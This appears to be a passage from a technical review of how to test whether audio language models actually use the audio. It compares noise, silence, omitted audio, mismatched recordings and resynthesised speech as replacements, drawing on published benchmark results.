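The wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions can determine how a noise test turns out. In *MuChoMusic*, Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024) collected 1,187 such questions about 644 music tracks and reported that audio language models relied too much on the text. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the questions to 11 text-only language models and told them to guess. Eight got more than half right, and the best reached 56.4%, where random guessing would give about 25%. When noise replaced the music, audio language models lost little accuracy, and one improved. Another, OpenMU, refused to answer, so Zang and colleagues couldn't score it.

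One question was "Which instrument initiates the piece?", with the options "synthesizer", "rueful tune", "acoustic guitar" and "vocals". Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model, ruled out "rueful tune" because a tune isn't an instrument, and correctly picked "acoustic guitar" because many songs start with one.

Zang and colleagues used a method they call RUListening to replace the wrong options while keeping the recordings, questions and correct answers. They first had a language model write a pool of wrong options for each question, usually at least 48. They then gave a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer with three of these at a time, and kept the wrong option to which it gave the highest probability. They repeated this until four were left. This selection does not use noise. The final test includes each question four times, leaving out a different one of the four wrong options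 each time.

The aim was to raise what they call the perceptual index of each question:

PI = p(wrong options | question) / p(all options | question)

Here p is the probability that the text-only model assigns. An index near 1 means the text points to a wrong answer. For one question about what provides the rhythm, the correct answer was "quick drumming rhythm" and the original wrong options were "vocal harmonies", "soulful melody" and "lyrical depth". Replacing these wrong options with others such as "walking bass line" and "tambourine shuffle" raised the index from 0.05 to 0.97. The average over all questions rose from 0.43 to 0.86.

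Once the questions were finished, Zang and colleagues checked them by giving four audio language models 10-second noise clips. The models' scores fell to about the guessing rate or below it, with Qwen2-Audio losing the most and Audio Flamingo 2 the least. On the original questions, noise had significantly lowered the scores of only two models, and neither fell close to the guessing rate.

The recordings, questions and correct answers were the same in both tests, so a noise result applies to a model on a particular set of items. The selection method also affects how to interpret the new scores. The index would be 0.75 if a text-only model had no preference among four options. The new average of 0.86 means that the text now favours wrong answers, so a model that answers from the text can score below the guessing rate. The chance-corrected ratio is then negative, and a very low score with noise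 may mean only that the options are misleading.

In *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) gave two Gemini models multiple-choice questions about music presented as recordings, sheet-music images or scores written as text. They took most of the wrong options from the piece itself, such as other pitches from the same melody. When they replaced the music with noise or nonsense, or removed it, accuracy fell clearly but stayed above the 20% expected from guessing. They suggest choosing wrong options that are harder to rule out.

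### When noise does worse than no audio

Running both conditions is worthwhile because their results can differ. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on written reasoning based on detailed descriptions of sounds. Some of the reasoning includes phrases such as "Let me listen again", followed by a second look at the evidence. They tested the model before and after this training on MMAU's 1,000-question subset and on MMAR.

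| Input | MMAU, before | MMAU, after | MMAR, before | MMAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real audio | 74.6% | 78.2% | 57.9% | 63.7% |
| Noise | 49.2% | 48.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| No audio | 48.4% | 58.7% | 34.6% | 39.3% |

Before the training, the model scored about the same with noise as with no audio. Afterwards, it scored 9.8 points lower with noise than with no audio on MMAU, and 7.9 points lower on MMAR. Each benchmark has 1,000 questions, so the 95% margin of error on each gap is at most about ±6 points, and the choice of questions probably doesn't explain either gap. But both gaps come from a single training run, and another run might give different ones.

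The trained model seems to rely more on sound than the original when the audio is replaced with noise, but less when the audio is removed. On MMAU, noise lowers the trained model's score by 29.3 points and the original's by 25.4. Removing the audio lowers the trained model's score by 19.5 points and the original's by 26.2.

Kim and colleagues conclude from the higher scores without audio that the model became better at reasoning from text. They take the larger loss with noise to mean that the trained model "actively grounds its reasoning in the acoustic evidence" and is misled when that evidence is corrupted.

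The second conclusion is questionable because noise isn't evidence for any of the answers. A person who heard only noise would guess from the question. If the trained model did the same, it would score about 58.7% on MMAU, as it does without audio. The noise may instead be disrupting the model in a way that has little to do with how it uses real recordings. For example, training on detailed descriptions of sounds might have made the model more likely to describe sounds that aren't in the noise and then reason from them.

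Other models sometimes invent sounds in this way. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports a test that mixed white noise into recordings until the noise had 100 times the power of the original sound. Audio Flamingo 3 still described sounds that weren't there, while a Qwen2.5 model sometimes wrote that it could hear nothing. If Qwen2.5-Omni-7B responded to pure noise as that Qwen2.5 model did before Kim and colleagues trained it, that could explain why its scores with noise and with no audio were so close.

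Mismatched audio could distinguish between the two explanations if each replacement recording fits one of the wrong options. For a question whose correct answer is "cow" and whose wrong options include "dog", the tester would play barking. Unlike noise, barking is an ordinary sound that supports a particular answer. The trained model should choose "dog" more often than the original model does if the training made it rely more on sound, but about equally often if the training only made it easier to disrupt with noise.

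## Silence, no audio or another recording as the replacement

Noise can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the missing recording, so many testers use silence, no audio or a recording from another item instead. These replacements have side effects too. Silence changes answers even to questions that need no sound, leaving the audio out changes the format of the input, and another recording can support a wrong answer.

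### Silence on questions that need no sound

The arithmetic test in which a model's score stayed at 79.15% was part of a wider study by Li, Lin and Lee. They gave six audio language models written questions on arithmetic (GSM8K), school science (ARC-Challenge) and general academic knowledge (MMLU). The models answered from the text alone and then with five seconds of silence, Gaussian noise at −40 dBFS or an everyday sound. The text contained everything needed to answer, so the added audio should have made no difference.

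Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score was unchanged, but Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on the science questions fell from 78.8% to 76.3% with silence and to 74.4% with noise. The 95% margin on each drop is about ±2.3 points. On arithmetic, Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy fell by about 1 point with either silence or noise, which could be chance.

The table gives the share of items that changed between right and wrong for each pair of conditions.

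| Model and questions | No audio to silence | No audio to noise | Silence to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, arithmetic | 10.2% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, science | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, arithmetic | 13.0% | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, science | 15.7% | 16.6% | 11.3% |

In every row, adding an audio input changed more answers than switching that input from silence to noise. Both models ran at temperature zero, so random word choice doesn't explain the changes. Small numerical differences between runs might explain some of them, and Li, Lin and Lee report no repeat run without audio that would measure how many. But these differences should affect all three columns about equally.

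Li, Lin and Lee varied the length of the audio from 1 to 30 seconds and the loudness of the noise from −60 to −20 dBFS, and the effect grew with both. A tester who replaces recordings with 30 seconds of silence, or with noise at −20 dBFS, therefore uses the most disruptive settings in this study. The increase with temperature was largest for everyday sounds. An instruction to focus on the text or audio "that contains useful information" did not reliably help.

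The effect may differ in size in substitution tests, where the question usually refers to the recording. A model that can ignore silence while doing arithmetic may refuse to answer when asked which animal is in a silent clip.

### Silence compared with no audio

He and colleagues replaced the audio with 30 seconds of silence, which they preferred to noise for isolating what models can work out from text. With silence, five models averaged 49.8% on MMAU's 1,000-question subset, where guessing gives 25.5%. On MMSU, a 5,000-question benchmark of spoken language, they averaged 37.8%, against 25.0% for guessing.

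For MMAR, He and colleagues report an average of 36.6%, compared with 29.3% for guessing. The true average is probably lower, because they give Kimi-Audio's score as 46.5% in one place and 40.5% in another. Only 40.5% is consistent with that model's scores on the parts of the benchmark, and using it lowers the average to 35.4%.

Foo and colleagues left the audio out completely instead of replacing it with silence, citing the findings of Li, Lin and Lee. Without audio, the eight models they tested kept on average 65% of their score on MMAU, 61% on MMAR and 72% on MMAU-Pro, with single models ranging from 43% to 84%. After correction for guessing, the three averages fall to 45%, 18% and 42%, so the "60–72%" in their abstract overstates what the models can do without the sound.

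Models can also do better without the audio. On MMAU, an average of 29.1% of items went from right to wrong without the recording, and the accuracies imply that 5.1% went from wrong to right. On the open-ended questions in MMAU-Pro, the models scored 67.9% without the recordings and 66.0% with them.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni, so its scores might seem to show whether silence and no audio give the same result.

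| | MMAU subset | MMAR |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, real audio | 71.5% | 56.7% |
| He and colleagues, 30 seconds of silence | 48.5% | 32.4% |
| Foo and colleagues, real audio | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Foo and colleagues, no audio | 48.7% | 41.3% |

On MMAU, the model scores almost the same with silence as with no audio. On MMAR, it scores 8.9 points higher with no audio than with silence, which changes the conclusion about how much it relies on sound. After correction for guessing, the model keeps 11% of its MMAR score in one of the two studies and 35% in the other.

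This difference cannot be attributed to silence alone, because the model also scored 7.2 points higher on MMAR with real audio in the study by Foo and colleagues. They used a language model to read answers that pattern matching missed, which can raise scores in every condition, and the prompts may also have differed. He and colleagues took some of their real-audio scores from official sources instead of running the models themselves. The drop on MMAR is 24.3 points in one study and 22.6 in the other, so silence and no audio may have had similar effects. A fair comparison needs the same prompt, scorer and items in every condition.

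### Using silence to select questions

He and colleagues also used silence to sort the 571,118 questions in AudioMCQ, a training set they had built. Three models answered each question with the audio replaced by 30 seconds of silence. Questions that at least two models answered correctly went into the "weak audio-contribution" group, and the rest went into the "strong" group. The weak group contained 54.8% of the questions.

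Lucky guesses put some questions in the wrong group. When three models guess independently among four options, at least two are right 15.6% of the time (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³), so about one in six questions that need the sound would count as weak. The strong group also includes questions the models would get wrong even with the real recording, because the filter never tests them with it.

The labels also depend on the three models that produced them, so a question that needs sound for one model may not need it for another. A public challenge on audio question answering, DCASE 2026 Task 5, used 19,480 questions from the strong group as its training set. Nam (2026), in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, gave these questions to a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, with empty audio. It answered 11,441 (59%) correctly. It may be better at inferring answers from the wording, or it may have seen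 some of the source material in training.

The challenge's evaluation questions went through more checks. According to *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026), the organisers combined the silence test with a measure of how predictable each option is, a common-sense check by a language model, and human review. The 3,000 questions that passed form ADQA-Bench. A low score with silence on this benchmark partly results from this selection, so it is weaker evidence of reliance on sound than the same score on an unfiltered benchmark.

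He and colleagues then tested whether the sorting helps training. They first trained Qwen2.5-Omni on a mixture of weak and strong questions. They continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on either another mixture or strong questions only. Strong questions gave the better result on all the benchmarks:

| Second stage of training | MMAU subset | MMAU full test | MMAR | MMSU |
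|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | 74.2% | 74.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Strong questions only | 76.4% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 71.7% |

Nam's attempt with Qwen3-Omni was less successful. Nam trained the model on questions it got right with the real clip but wrong with both empty and mismatched audio, plus a few examples with empty audio. The best run scored 66.0%, compared with 65.9% for the original model under the same scoring, and two repeats with different random seeds scored lower than the original.

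Post-training can raise a model's accuracy without improving its use of sound. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2-Audio's MMAU score by 14.8 points. The same training with every recording replaced by silence still raised the score by 7.6 points when the model was tested on real audio, so about half of the gain did not require any sound in training.

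Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, trained two models on the 19,480 strong questions and measured their reliance on audio on four benchmarks before and after training. The reliance score is accuracy with the real recording minus the average of accuracy with silence and with mismatched audio. In the six cases where accuracy clearly rose, by 11 to 14 points, the reliance score also rose, by 4.5 to 9.3 points, so the right recording mattered more after training. But average accuracy with silence and mismatched audio rose too, by 4 to 8 points, so between a third and two-thirds of each improvement didn't depend on the right recording. On MMAU, both models' reliance scores fell, and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy dropped by 13.5 points.

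### A recording from another item

Mismatched audio is an ordinary recording, so the audio encoder handles it much as it would the original. But it can be evidence for a wrong answer, such as when barking replaces the sound in a question about a cow. A model that bases its answer on such a clip has used the sound correctly but is marked wrong.

In *Mizar*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared mismatched audio with silence on a small audio language model of the same name, with 159 million parameters. They took the mismatched audio from the same domain as the original. The table also includes Nam's results for Qwen3-Omni with empty audio.

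| Model and questions | Real audio | Silence or empty | Another recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar, MMAU | 52.9% | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| Mizar, MMAR | 42.4% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Mizar, ADQA-Bench subset | 36.0% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni, challenge development set | 65.9% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, sample of challenge training set | 89.3% | 57.2% | 45.7% |

On MMAU, Mizar lost 8.2 points with silence and 9.2 with another recording, and on the other two benchmarks the two replacements had nearly equal effects. The exception is the last row, where Qwen3-Omni answered 57.2% of the questions correctly with empty audio and 11.5 points fewer with the wrong recording. This is probably because a wrong recording lowers accuracy most when the model would otherwise have answered correctly from the text. On the development set, the model was already near the guessing rate with empty audio, so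 a wrong recording could not lower its accuracy much further.

A mismatched recording can also lead to a correct answer. On the challenge's development set, Qwen3-Omni got 657 questions right with the real clip but wrong with empty audio. With a mismatched clip, it got 283 of these (43%) right, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of those clips may have happened to fit the answer, or the empty input may have caused errors on questions the model could otherwise have answered. Testing with empty audio alone would have counted all 657 questions as needing the right recording.

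How the tester picks the replacement recordings affects the lowest score a model can get. Suppose half of the callers in the clinic example are distressed, and a model judges distress entirely from the voice. If the tester pairs each transcript with the audio from a randomly chosen call, the replacement has the same label half the time and the model scores 50%, the guessing rate. If the tester uses only recordings with the opposite label, the model scores 0%. The second design makes it easier to see whether the model follows the voice, but the correction for guessing no longer applies.

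Like Cho and colleagues, the tester should make sure that no item gets its own recording back. The tester should also decide whether to take replacements from the same category as the original. Nam tried both, and clips from the same category gave slightly higher scores than clips from other categories (29.9% against 27.4% on the development set), perhaps because they more often had the same answer as the original.

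### Mismatched audio in a fusion classifier

The same method works on models that aren't built on a language model. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, trained a model to estimate the severity of depression from the transcript, audio and video of interviews. The target was each participant's total on an eight-item questionnaire. For each of the 56 people in the test set, they replaced the audio with another participant's and kept the transcript and video the same. They then swapped the transcript and the video in the same way, one at a time.

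Averaged over five training runs, swapping the audio changed none of the predicted totals, swapping the video changed 5%, and swapping the transcript changed 81–82%. Tang and colleagues compared whole-number totals because any change of input shifts the model's continuous estimates slightly. Swapping the audio therefore shifted the estimates, but never by enough to change a total.

The replacements were real participants' audio, so unfamiliar input can't explain why the predictions stayed the same. The model did not rely on the audio. The test doesn't show whether the sound of an interview reveals depression, for two reasons. The audio input was a set of standard acoustic measurements averaged over each utterance, which loses most of the detail of how someone speaks. Tang and colleagues also trained the text branch first and then froze it, so the full model started from a working text-only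 solution. A version trained on the audio features alone did no better than predicting nearly the same total for everyone.

Replacing one recording with another can also change the length of the input, which a model may use as a cue. The interviews in Tang and colleagues' study differed in length, and they padded the shorter ones with zeros. In the final model, they kept the encoders from processing the padding. When they let audio-only and video-only versions process it, agreement with the true totals rose from almost nothing to about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The number of utterances alone gave 0.14, so those versions were probably picking up the length of the interview. If a model can do this, a tester who swaps recordings of different lengths may confuse the effect of the length with the effect of the voice. Choosing replacements of about the same length avoids the problem.

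### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained model may do worse after a replacement because it no longer has the evidence in the original recording, or because the new input is unlike anything in its training. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. The same problem affects any test that changes a trained model's input.

Activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a language model affect its answer, involves a similar choice. Researchers run the model on an original input and a corrupted one, then copy internal vectors from one run into the other. To corrupt the input, they can add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent a word, or swap the word for another that makes an equally ordinary sentence, such as "Rome" for "Paris". The noise may produce vectors that no real word would, so a part of the model can look important only because it reacts to those unusual vectors.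 An input with a swapped word, called a counterfactual input, avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which word the researcher chose.

White noise in place of a recording resembles the first kind of corruption, and mismatched audio resembles the second, though mismatched audio can still create an unusual combination. A fusion classifier trained on matching pairs has probably never received the transcript "I'm fine" with a recording of someone asking for an appointment. A recording of another caller saying "I'm fine" would be closer to the training data, but it is hard to find another caller saying the same words for anything longer than a stock phrase.

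Models differ in how much silence they have processed. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds, so encoders that keep this step have often processed silence after speech. Clips of silence alone are less common, and speech recognisers sometimes output words for them. A tester who plays silence to a words-only pipeline should therefore read the transcript it produces. The kind of silence also matters, because a file of zeros lacks the faint background sound that a microphone picks up in a quiet room.

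Training can also teach a model a specific response to silence or missing audio. Nam added examples with empty audio to the training data and set the correct response to "Cannot be determined from the audio." A model trained this way may decline to answer when the audio is missing, even if it could work out the answer from the text. Its score would then fall sharply, but the fall would reflect its training on empty audio rather than how it uses real recordings.

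The original recording can itself be unfamiliar to the model. *UA-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on underwater sounds, replacing each of 2,600 clips with silence of the same length. On the most detailed labels, Voxtral-Mini scored 1.4 points higher with silence than with the recordings (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2 points). The recordings may have been so unlike the model's training data that they lowered its score.

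Silence and mismatched audio have different weaknesses, so testing with both helps show whether the choice of replacement affected the result. If the two lead to similar scores, as they did for Mizar, neither the oddness of silence nor false evidence in the other recordings is likely to explain much of the drop. If the scores differ, the higher one better shows what the model can do without the right recording. In Nam's training sample, accuracy fell by 43.6 points with a mismatched clip but by 32.1 with empty audio. So at most 32.1 points of the larger drop came from the missing evidence, and the rest came from the wrong clip.

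It is therefore better to report each score separately than to average them, as Cho and colleagues do to reduce dependence on either replacement. For Nam's sample, averaging would give a drop of 37.9 points, which describes neither condition.

### Choosing a replacement

The right choice depends on what is being tested and on which inputs the model accepts. Leaving the audio out is the most direct test of how well a model can answer from the text alone. Mismatched audio is usually the better main test of whether a particular recording affects the answer, with silence as a check.

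| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words, voices and events, but not length, or loudness if matched | A sound that few training clips resemble, which can disrupt the model | When the model needs an audio signal, as a check on another replacement |
| Silence | Everything except length | An input that may be unfamiliar, or that the model has learned to treat as missing audio | When the model can't run without audio, or to compare with published silence scores |
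| No audio | Everything, including the audio part of the input | A different input format, which may improve the answers or lead to refusals | To measure what the model can answer from text, if it accepts text alone |
| Random recording from another item | The link between the recording and the item | Evidence for a wrong answer or, by chance, the right one, and a new length unless matched | To measure reliance with ordinary sound, especially in fusion classifiers |
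| Recording that fits a chosen wrong answer | The evidence for the right answer | Deliberate evidence for a known wrong answer | To test whether the model follows the sound |

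## Replacing the recording with synthesised speech of the same words

Resynthesis replaces the sound of the recording but keeps the spoken words, whereas noise, silence or a recording from another item removes both. The tester gives the original transcript to a text-to-speech (TTS) engine and uses the new clip in place of the recording. In the clinic example, the model would receive a synthetic voice saying "I'm fine" without the tremor.

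The synthesised clip keeps the words but lacks the original delivery, voice and background. If the model's answers stay the same, it probably worked from the words. The test is especially useful for audio language models whose only text input is a question. For example, the models that Foo and colleagues tested lost 27.7 points on speech questions, and resynthesis would show how much of that loss a plain reading of the words could recover.

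A drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to one cause, because synthesised speech removes the original delivery, voice and background sound all at once. Recordings of television comedy, for example, include audience laughter, which may reveal sarcasm as clearly as the speaker's tone does. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, used speech-enhancement software to reduce the laughter before testing models on sarcasm.

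In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested a model that rates emotion on numerical scales from sound alone. They replaced the podcast clips in its test set with synthesised speech of the same words, then compared the model's ratings with human ratings of the original clips. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement on valence (how positive or negative the speaker sounds) fell from 0.634 with the original clips to 0.386 with synthesised speech. Agreement on arousal (how calm or excited the speaker sounds) fell from 0.745 to 0.041. The model could therefore predict valence partly from the words, but it needed the original sound to predict arousal.

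A version whose main layers had no training on emotion scored 0.592 for agreement on valence with the original recordings and 0.015 with synthesised speech. The two versions did almost equally well on real speech, but only the one whose main layers were trained on emotion could judge valence from the words.

### Making the clips

The speech engine should read exactly what the speaker said, including repeated words and fillers such as "um". Automatic transcripts are risky because they can contain wrong words. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used transcripts with a word error rate of 34.7%, so part of the fall in valence may come from these errors rather than the missing tone. Numbers are safer spelled out, because an engine may read a string of digits as one large number. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports this problem from building a benchmark for voice agents.

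Punctuation in the transcript can reveal the answer in the synthesised clip, since a speech engine often raises the pitch at a question mark. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes the same problem with written transcripts. In a task of telling questions from statements, the final punctuation mark would have revealed the label, so the study used sentences without punctuation.

The next choice is the speech engine and its voice. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed voice and instructed the engine to speak neutrally. An engine's default delivery may not be neutral. In a listening test in *Going Retro* (2023), most listeners rated the emotional tone of clips made with Google voices as neutral or positive, even when the intended tone was negative. If the synthetic caller sounds cheerful, a model may answer "not distressed" because of the new voice rather than because the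 original is missing.

A TTS clip rarely has the same length as the original. To match the lengths, *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) adjusted the speaking rate, stretched the audio slightly, padded the end, and discarded clips that still gave the model a different number of audio vectors. But length is also part of the delivery. In the English clips that Sun and colleagues used, sarcastic lines last 5.77 seconds on average and the others 4.45 seconds, so matching the length preserves a clue to whether a line is sarcastic. Running the test with and without matching shows how much that clue matters. The tester can match loudness by scaling each new clip to the RMS level of the original, as with noise.

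A recognition check then shows whether the words survived. The tester runs a speech recogniser on both versions of each clip and computes the word error rate against the true transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. The new clips can also be clearer than the originals. In the *CLASH* test, TTS lowered the word error rate in English by 15.4 points and the character error rate in Chinese by 30.4 points. Clearer words can raise a model's score and so hide some of the harm from losing the original delivery.

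The last check is a listening test with people who don't know the original labels. If the delivery is supposed to be neutral, their ratings of its tone should not correlate with those labels. But the words can also influence the ratings, and listeners may rate "I lost my job today" as sad even when the engine says it flatly. Filtering out most of the words beforehand reduces this problem. If the delivery is supposed to convey a particular tone, listeners should be able to identify it. *Hear2Act* (2026), a benchmark on whether prosody changes what an assistant does, includes a check of this kind before the main test.

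One voice, like a single noise file, isn't enough to support a general conclusion. The tester can synthesise each item in several voices, average the results for each item, and repeat part of the test with a second speech engine, as *Hear2Act* does.

### Separating the effect of synthesis from the effect of delivery

A model may answer differently because the speech is synthetic. This effect seems modest when the question is only about the words. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026), the rate at which four models followed a contradictory transcript changed by at most 4.2 points after resynthesis. The effect could be larger for questions about emotion, where small irregularities in a synthetic voice might resemble emotional cues.

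The simplest control is a second human reading, in which someone other than the original speaker reads the transcript in an even tone, ideally without knowing the label. If this reading and the TTS version lower the score equally, the artificial sound of TTS probably isn't the cause. If only the TTS version lowers it, the tester shouldn't attribute the drop to the loss of the original speaker's delivery.

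Another control is to change the voice but keep the original delivery. *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization* (2026) describes a system that does this to hide a speaker's identity, and a version that uses a default delivery instead. Listeners matched 94.3% of the clips with preserved delivery to the intended reading of the sentence. In an invented example, a model scores 80% on the originals, 77% with a new voice and the original delivery, and 66% with a new voice and the default delivery. Changing the voice, background and sound quality lowers the score by 3 points, and then changing little except the delivery lowers it by another 11.

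Sun and colleagues checked their TTS results against a different way of removing delivery. They evened out the loudness of the original recordings and flattened the pitch, completely in English but only by half in Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words. The table gives Qwen3-Omni's AUROC on sarcasm, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sarcastic clip higher than a randomly chosen sincere one. Guessing gives 0.5.

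| Clips | Original | Flattened | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.695 |
| English | 0.775 | 0.669 | 0.687 |
| Mandarin, with earlier dialogue as text | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.766 |
| English, with earlier dialogue as text | 0.780 | 0.682 | 0.707 |

The two methods gave similar scores even though flattening made the words harder to recognise and TTS made them easier, so the drop is unlikely to be a side effect of either one. When Sun and colleagues compared Mandarin clips only with others from the same conversation, the loss from flattening shrank from 0.046 to 0.006. Most of the original recordings' advantage in Mandarin therefore apparently came from differences between conversations rather than from the tone of individual lines.

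The two methods' results differed much more for the model's yes-or-no answers. On the Mandarin clips, of which 11.4% are sarcastic, Qwen3-Omni called 14.4% of the flattened versions sarcastic but 30.8% of the TTS versions. The synthetic voice made the model more likely to say "yes" without making it worse at ranking the clips. A tester looking only at the answers could mistake this shift for a loss of evidence.

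### When the engine predicts the delivery

The main pitfall is that synthesised speech always has some delivery, and a TTS engine bases that delivery on the text. The engine learned from recordings of people speaking, in which sad sentences usually sound sad, so its reading of "I lost my job today" may sound sad too, even without an instruction to do so. An engine can learn this without emotion labels. The lack of such labels in training was Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' reason for assuming that their engine's speech carried no emotion on average, so that assumption may be wrong.

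Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Helps for Cognitive State Tasks*, tried to exploit this tendency. They trained fusion classifiers that combine BERT, a text encoder, with a Whisper audio encoder, using TTS readings of the text as the audio. Their results show what a model can gain from training on synthetic speech. They don't measure how much a trained model relies on sound, because the study did not take a model trained on real speech and swap in TTS at test time.

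One of their datasets was IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations labelled for emotion. Their results table gives these F1 scores:

| Training and test input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Text only | 56.6 |
| Text and TTS from Matcha, an open-source engine | 57.6 |
| Text and TTS from OpenAI | 59.3 |
| Text and the real recordings | 63.4 |

Synthetic speech from the two engines added 1.0 and 2.7 points, compared with 6.8 for the real recordings. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 1.7 instead of 2.7.) Speech from the better engine therefore produced about 40% of the gain from real speech, although it carried no information about how the actors spoke.

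This is surprising because the engine works only from the text. A TTS clip is a function of the transcript T and the engine's random choices, and those choices have no connection to the speaker's actual emotion Y. In the notation used earlier,

I(Y; A_TTS | T) = 0

The synthesised clip therefore contains no information about the emotion beyond what is in the words. But a text encoder such as BERT doesn't extract all of that information, and a speech synthesiser trained on a lot of speech may turn a subtle hint in the wording into a tone that an audio encoder can easily detect.

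The gains could also come from the second encoder in the versions with TTS, which adds parameters and changes training. Soubki and colleagues report no control that replaces the synthetic speech with noise during training and testing. If a model trained on text and noise also reached 57.6 or 59.3, the gain would come from the larger model and not from anything in the speech. If it stayed at 56.6, the speech would have contributed something.

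Even then, the synthesised speech might be contributing something other than tone. The Whisper encoder was trained for transcription, so it could be supplying a second encoding of the words. Adding a version with the tone of the TTS flattened would help to separate these explanations. Soubki and colleagues' control tasks give some reason to doubt that tone is responsible. The speaker's emotion should not matter on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about written passages, yet adding TTS raised accuracy from 60.0% to 65.3% with Matcha and 67.1% with OpenAI. Soubki and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT handles the long passages poorly.

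If the TTS engine predicts some of the delivery from the text, a model that judges only the tone can score above chance on the TTS clips, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it used the words. The drop in score from real speech to TTS will also understate the model's reliance on delivery, because the TTS clips still contain the part of the delivery that the text predicts.

The tester can check for this leakage by training a small classifier to predict the original labels from the pitch, loudness and timing of the TTS clips. If it does better than chance on new clips, the engine's delivery carries some information about the labels. The near-zero arousal result from Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggests that their engine leaked little about arousal, but it isn't conclusive, because their measure also falls towards zero when a model's ratings are all nearly the same, even if they rank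 the clips correctly. Instructing the engine to speak neutrally should reduce leakage, as should flattening the TTS clips. A more thorough solution is to choose the delivery independently of the words.

### One text in several deliveries

In the reverse design, the tester synthesises the same sentence several times with different deliveries and counts how often the model's answer changes. A model that uses only the words will give every version the same answer, apart from random variation. Because each sentence occurs with every delivery, the model can't infer the delivery from the words.

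Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, built the EMIS dataset from synthesised speech. A language model wrote 104 sentences with happy, sad, angry or neutral content. Some of the emotional sentences name the emotion, and others only imply it. Three TTS engines each rendered every sentence in all four emotions, copying the delivery from recordings of emotional speech. This gave 1,248 clips.

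Four audio language models were then prompted to name the speaker's emotion using only the tone of voice and ignoring the meaning of the words. The table shows how often their answers matched the emotion of the voice and how often they matched the emotion of the words, averaged over the three engines. The last row gives the results for a classifier trained to recognise emotion from sound.

| Model | Emotion named: matches voice | Emotion named: matches words | Emotion implied: matches voice | Emotion implied: matches words | Neutral words: matches voice |
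|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 26% | 96% | 28% | 90% | 34% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27% | 97% | 33% | 77% | 39% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26% | 98% | 30% | 73% | 25% |
| SALMONN | 28% | 84% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Sound-based classifier | 50% | 30% | 49% | 32% | 49% |

A model that always follows the words matches the voice exactly 25% of the time, because only one of the four deliveries fits each sentence. When the sentence named the emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 matched the words in 100% of cases and the voice in 25% on one engine's clips. But a low match with the voice doesn't always mean that a model follows the words. When the words only implied an emotion, SALMONN matched both the words and the voice at close to the guessing rate.

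The clips limit how well any model could do. In a listening test, 40 people identified the intended emotion in 39.4%, 58.1% and 62.0% of the clips from the three engines, compared with 70.8% of real recordings. The models' failure to match the voice on the first engine's clips is weak evidence, since people often couldn't either. The classifier's results show that clips from all three engines contain usable cues, although its training data came from the same collection as the recordings that the engines copied.

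In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), six models followed the words in 69% to 99% of trials when the words and the emotional tone disagreed, but in 21% to 65% of trials when the conflict involved sarcasm or pacing. A low figure could reflect a bias towards one answer rather than reliance on the voice. A model that calls most clips sarcastic will seem to follow the voice whenever the voice is sarcastic, so the test also needs sincere readings.

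The result can also depend on whether the model receives the deliveries one at a time or together. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested models that judge voice assistants' replies, keeping the transcript fixed while varying the emotion or its timing. The models often did better when they compared alternatives than when they judged a single case, as they would in normal use.

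### VoxParity and the words-only null test

Mangla's benchmark, VoxParity (September 2026), uses the reverse design to test which action a model chooses. It has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, such as banking, healthcare and emergency services. Each scenario has one transcript, and nearly all have at least two audio versions that call for different actions. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday. The agent should schedule the disconnection in the plain version, but put it on hold in the version where a medical monitor beeps in the background.

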